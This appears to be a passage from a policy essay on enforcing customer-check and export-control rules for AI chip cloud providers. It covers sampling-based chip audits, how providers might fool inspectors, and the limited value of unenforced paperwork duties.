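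Convictions are a worse guide. IFC Review's *A look at 20 years of anti money laundering* points out that a high number of convictions may mean that the police are catching launderers or that there is a lot of laundering. Rewarding governments for convictions could also lead dictatorships to convict innocent people.

Counting chips is probably the best first test for a regulator with few staff. An inspector gets the serial numbers of delivered chips from the manufacturer, picks some at random and asks to see them. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>). If 37 percent are missing, the share that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites, a sample of seven has a 96 percent chance. The inspector can then compare the number of chips with the hours billed to customers. A hall of 10,000 chips can sell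 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so a provider that has billed for 40 million should be able to show that the rest stood idle, for example from its electricity use.

A provider can cheat an inspection by moving in chips from another site beforehand, changing the labels or inventing a customer to account for unexplained hours of use. Inspectors can make this harder by visiting all of a company's sites on the same day and checking each chip's identity electronically. Even an accurate count does not show who is using the chips, so the regulator still needs to make test purchases or read customer files closely.

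A provider that expects a particular test can pass it without much difficulty, but passing all of them dishonestly takes more work. A customer invented to account for the chip-hours also needs an owner, a bank account and a plausible stream of payments. Regulators can make deception harder still by not announcing which test they will use.

### What unenforced duties are good for

Defenders of paper duties argue that these duties make later enforcement easier. A customer who signs a false statement about its owners creates evidence against itself, and prosecutors may find the lie easier to prove than the forbidden use of a chip. Singapore's fraud case depends on such statements. Old records can also help later investigators. Companies subject to the duty hire compliance staff and build systems, so they can respond faster when a regulator starts to enforce it, as American banks did in 1985.

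The evidence on countries gives this argument some support. Tax havens adopted strict ownership laws before the first shell-company experiment, in which their firms behaved better than those in rich countries. Latvia has made substantial progress since its 2018 evaluation, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL sixth round mutual evaluation report on Latvia* (2026), which summarises a review by the Council of Europe's evaluators. But when the havens adopted their laws, foreign governments were also threatening an important industry there. The laws may have been necessary, but they were probably not sufficient. The second shell-company experiment found no improvement after another decade of lawmaking.

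Unenforced customer checks also burden honest customers, who fill in forms that protect nobody, and small providers, who pay compliance staff to produce files for inspectors. The greater danger is that someone relies on the paperwork. If the United States let a country import chips without individual licences because it had passed a good customer-check law, and that law went unenforced, security would be weaker than with no law at all, because American officials would have stopped examining the shipments themselves.

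A state that cannot yet afford inspectors can still write a know-your-customer law that will be useful later. The law can make false statements an offence, require providers to keep records for at least five years, and have them store a copy where they cannot alter it without being noticed. A chip exporter can accept such a law as a start, but it should count the chips from the last delivery before it approves the next one.
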